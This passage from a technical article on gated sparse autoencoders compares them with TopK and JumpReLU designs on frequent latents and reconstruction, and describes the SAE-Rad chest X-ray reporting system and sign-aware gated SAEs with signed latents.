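In every design, the effects were more evenly spread in SAEs with a higher L0, and this trend was strongest in TopK SAEs. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs behaved almost identically, except on the residual stream at layer 31. The researchers warn against using this measure to judge the quality of the latents, but it shows no disadvantage from the gated design's different way of choosing latents.

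### Latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens

In the July study, gated SAEs did better than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on one measure: on Gemma's residual stream, they consistently had fewer latents that fire on over 10% of tokens. Anthropic's researchers had noticed the same difference between TopK and gated SAEs in June.

Such latents are a problem because they are often hard to interpret. A property present in every tenth token is unlikely to be as specific as, say, Arabic script. In the July study, very frequent JumpReLU latents tended to be less interpretable than others, though they were easier to interpret in sparser SAEs.

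Even in the SAEs with the highest L0, less than 0.06% of latents were this frequent, or fewer than 79 of 131,072. But they make up a larger share of L0 than of the dictionary, because each one fires on at least 10% of tokens and so adds at least 0.1 to L0. In an SAE with 78 of them, an average of at least 7.8 would be active on each token. All the SAEs in this comparison had an L0 below 100, so these latents would be a noticeable part of what a researcher has to read.

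Whether gated SAEs have fewer high-frequency latents depends on the threshold for "high". With a threshold of 1% of tokens, gated SAEs had about as many as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more at high L0. At an L0 of about 70, the JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had a small separate group of very frequent latents. The gated SAE had no such group, but it had extra latents that fired on between 1% and 10% of tokens.

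The training penalties may explain part of this difference. The L1 penalty on the gate path grows with activation strength, so a latent that fires strongly on many tokens is penalized more in a gated SAE than in the other two designs. The July study doesn't test this explanation.

### Are gated SAEs near the limit without frequent latents?

The July researchers expected that changing JumpReLU's loss could reduce the number of very frequent latents. They added in a footnote that this might bring JumpReLU's reconstructions back towards those of gated SAEs. They thought it plausible that gated SAEs are close to the best trade-off any SAE can reach without very frequent latents.

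If they are right, JumpReLU's lead comes from a few dense latents that are harder to understand, so a researcher who wants a readable dictionary might prefer the gated SAE despite its slightly worse reconstructions. Researchers could test this directly by training JumpReLU SAEs with an added penalty on latents that fire very often, then checking whether their trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction drops to the level of gated SAEs.

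The July results include some evidence against the conjecture. In the sparsest SAEs, almost no latents were very frequent in any design, yet the researchers report that JumpReLU beat gated SAEs at every level of sparsity. Very frequent latents therefore can't explain much of the gap in the sparsest SAEs, but they could explain more of it at high L0, where they are more common.

### Do better reconstructions lead to better results on tasks?

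A better trade-off between L0 and squared error does not always make an SAE better. In an extreme example from Gao and colleagues, an SAE with unlimited latents could give every possible activation vector its own latent. It would reconstruct every input perfectly with one active latent, but its dictionary would have no structure to learn from.

They therefore also tested their TopK SAEs in ways closer to practical use. They measured how well the best single latent could do each of 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language. They also removed latents one at a time and measured whether the effect was concentrated on a few possible next tokens. Both scores generally improved as K, the number of active latents, increased. But simple descriptions of the latents, based on patterns of tokens, became less accurate. The trends broke down when K approached the 768 dimensions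 of GPT-2 Small's activations. The best L0 thus depends on what a researcher wants to do with the SAE.

*SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task*, a 2024 Alignment Forum post, compared SAE designs on one well-understood task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "After Anna and Tom finished lunch, Tom handed the bill to", a language model should continue with "Anna". Earlier researchers had worked out which parts of a small model do this, and the post compared SAE latents with features that people had built using that knowledge. It tested whether editing a few latents could change the model's answer in the intended way.

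SAEs trained on text from this task came close to matching the hand-built features. Gated SAEs beat standard SAEs in every case, and a June 2024 update reported that TopK SAEs beat gated ones in most cases. The three types ranked in the same order in OpenAI's reconstruction tests. The usual training measures, L0 and loss recovered, were useful guides on this task, since both correlated significantly with the quality of the edits, L0 more strongly.

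*SAEBench*, which tested more than 200 SAEs of several designs, including gated SAEs, found that gains on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably carry over to practical tasks. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries so that a small group of latents must also reconstruct the input on its own, did slightly worse on those measures but were substantially better than the other designs at separating concepts. A small lead in reconstruction, like JumpReLU's over gated SAEs, is therefore weak evidence that one design will be more useful than another.

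### From preferred method to baseline

When the DeepMind team announced the gated SAE in April 2024, it called the design its preferred way to train SAEs. But Gemma Scope, the large public collection of SAEs it released that August for the Gemma 2 models, used JumpReLU instead. Gemma Scope 2, which DeepMind released in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, also uses JumpReLU.

*Jumping Ahead* presents reconstruction quality and lower training compute as advantages of JumpReLU SAEs. All three designs received similar interpretability ratings, so the main remaining reason to prefer gated SAEs was that they had fewer latents that activate very often.

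Two open-source libraries for training SAEs, SAELens and dictionary_learning, still support the gated design alongside TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Researchers proposing new designs often include a gated SAE in their comparisons because the code and the original results are easy to find. Others have kept the gate and changed other parts of the design, as in the two cases below.

### Writing chest X-ray reports

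Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, used a modified gated SAE to write radiology reports. The usual approach is to connect an image model to a language model and train the two together on many X-rays, which is expensive. Their system, SAE-Rad, trains only an SAE and leaves both models unchanged. It works as follows:

1. Rad-DINO, an image model for X-rays, turns each chest X-ray into one vector that summarises the image. The SAE splits this vector into active latents from a dictionary of 49,152.
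2. For each latent, the system collects the doctors' reports on the images that activate it most strongly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, reads these reports and writes a description of the latent, such as a pacemaker or fluid around one lung.
3. For a new X-ray, the system finds the latents that are active above a cut-off. The language model combines their descriptions into a report.

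The SAE is trained with the same changes to the gated loss as in *Jumping Ahead*. Its dictionary vectors can have any length, the penalty is weighted by those lengths, and the auxiliary loss trains the decoder too. Its encoder also doesn't subtract the decoder's offset from the input.

The researchers trained the SAE on about 240,000 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset, and tested the system on 3,403 others. RadFact uses a language model to check whether the sentences in a generated report agree with the doctor's report. The CheXpert score measures agreement on 14 common findings, and BLEU-4 counts matching sequences of words. Higher scores are better on all three.

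| System | RadFact | CheXpert | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report from the most similar training image | 30.0 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| CheXagent | 36.9 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| SAE-Rad | 37.2 | 34.3 | 1.9 |
| MAIRA-1 | 47.8 | 38.6 | 14.2 |
| MAIRA-2 | 50.4 | 41.6 | 23.1 |

SAE-Rad nearly matched CheXagent, a public model trained on X-rays, on RadFact and scored much higher on the 14 findings. It scored lowest on BLEU-4, which the researchers expected because they hadn't trained it to imitate the doctors' writing style. The two MAIRA systems did better on every measure, but they are not public, so the researchers copied their scores from the original papers. MAIRA-2 was also trained on more than twice as many X-rays.

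A specialist radiologist then corrected 165 sentences from 30 reports generated by SAE-Rad, CheXagent and the simple method in the first row. SAE-Rad's reports needed 7% fewer edits, and clinically significant errors were almost half as common. This result is only suggestive, because one radiologist reviewed so few reports.

These scores are weak evidence about gating because none of the other systems uses an SAE. In a more relevant test, the modified gated SAE had a lower L0 and a lower squared error than an ungated SAE trained with the method of Conerly and colleagues. The researchers don't report results for a TopK SAE or the original gated SAE on this test.

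Their other experiments compared SAEs of different sizes and densities. In these runs, the dictionary of 49,152 latents scored 33.8 on RadFact, one half as large scored 29.5, and one twice as large scored 32.2. Reducing the sparsity penalty, which makes SAEs denser, lowered the score to 29.7 for the middle size and 29.6 for the largest. It raised the smallest dictionary's score slightly, to 30.2, although the researchers write that denser SAEs did worse in general.

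### One latent for two opposite directions

The latents of a gated SAE can only be zero or positive. If a language model stores "pressure too high" along one direction and "pressure too low" along the opposite one, a gated SAE needs two latents, each with its own dictionary direction, to represent them. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) also allows negative latents, so one latent can cover both.

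Each latent has two thresholds, δ⁺ and δ⁻. It outputs a positive value from the magnitude path if its gate pre-activation is above δ⁺, a negative value if the pre-activation is below −δ⁻, and zero otherwise.

For example, if a latent has both thresholds at 0.5, and its gate pre-activation and magnitude both equal the input's projection onto its dictionary direction, then a projection of 2 gives an output of 2, 0.3 gives 0, and −3 gives −3. An ordinary gated latent would output 0 for a projection of −3, so the SAE would need a second latent to represent it.

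The training loss keeps the three terms of the gated loss. Its sparsity penalty applies to the amount by which the magnitude of the gate pre-activation exceeds the threshold. This excess is 1.5 for the projection of 2 and 2.5 for the projection of −3. The auxiliary loss measures how well these same values, with their signs, reconstruct the input through a frozen decoder.

Signed latents save parameters only if enough features come in opposite pairs. If a fraction p of the features do, an SAE with signed latents needs 1 − p/2 times as many latents, but each latent has three extra parameters. For activation vectors with d dimensions, signed latents save parameters overall when p is above 6/(d + 3). The two language models in the study have 2,048-dimensional activations, so about 0.3% of the features would be enough. This assumes, as the researchers' code does, that the encoder reuses the dictionary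 directions instead of having its own matrix.

The main experiment compared signed SAEs with 16,384 latents to gated SAEs with 32,768, both at an L0 of 64. The activations came from a middle layer of each of two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. R² is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, and a perfect SAE would score 1.

| Site | Change in R² with signed latents | Change in share of dead latents |
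|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP | +0.016 | −74 points |
| Pythia-1B, attention | −0.008 | −35 points |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.0005 | −54 points |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP | +0.022 | −82 points |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention | −0.007 | −62 points |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.001 | −41 points |

With half the latents, the signed SAEs reconstructed the activations about as well as the gated ones, and far fewer of their latents were dead. Some of the drop in dead latents comes from size alone, since a smaller dictionary has fewer latents that can go unused. Compared with gated SAEs with 16,384 latents, the signed SAEs' share of dead latents was still about 50 percentage points lower at the MLP outputs, but it was only 2 points lower on Pythia's residual stream and 10 points higher on SmolLM3's.

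The gated SAEs in this study also built their encoder from the dictionary directions, so their many dead latents may not reflect the original design. On the MLP output of Pythia-1B, 74% of the latents in the larger gated SAE were dead, but it still reconstructed better than an AbsTopK SAE of the same size with no dead latents (R² of 0.711 against 0.666). AbsTopK is a variant of TopK that keeps the K activations with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. It had a separate encoder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gating.

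Wieciech and colleagues also removed the auxiliary loss, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues hadn't tried in their published ablations. As one would expect from the gated loss, training failed. About 98% of the latents died, and only about two fired on each token however small the sparsity penalty was. When they kept the auxiliary loss, weights from 0.3 to 3 gave nearly the same trade-off.

Learning two thresholds made training less stable. On SmolLM3's residual stream, the full-size signed SAE often collapsed, and in the worst run its R² fell to −4.3, far below what a constant guess would score. The researchers kept the thresholds fixed for the first part of training, and the collapses typically began within a few steps of releasing them. Runs that also reset the thresholds of dead latents never collapsed. Neither did any of the 24 ordinary gated SAEs at this site, whose R² never fell below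 0.97.

The study was meant to put opposite concepts in one latent, but the researchers found that this rarely happened. They sampled 150 latents that fired in both directions and showed two language models text from each side, without identifying the SAE the examples came from. The models agreed on 135 latents and judged only 2 of these (1.5%) to represent opposite concepts. One of the two separated concrete, countable nouns from abstract plurals. In 64% of cases the two sides were unrelated, about the same rate as for sides paired at random.

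One reason for this is that the training loss rewards an SAE for putting any two features in one latent if they point in roughly opposite directions and seldom occur together, even if a person wouldn't call them opposites. A signed latent therefore saves space in the dictionary, but it can be harder to label than two ordinary latents because it often needs two unrelated descriptions.

The two directions have opposite effects on the language model. The researchers set a latent to a strong positive value and then to a strong negative one, and compared how each edit changed the probabilities of all possible next tokens. On a scale where 1 means the changes were exact opposites, signed latents averaged 0.83. The same test on two gated latents pointing in nearly opposite directions gave scores between −0.71 and −0.38, so both edits tended to change the predictions in similar ways. AbsTopK latents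 scored between 0.83 and 0.99, which suggests that the effect comes from the signed activations and doesn't require the gate.
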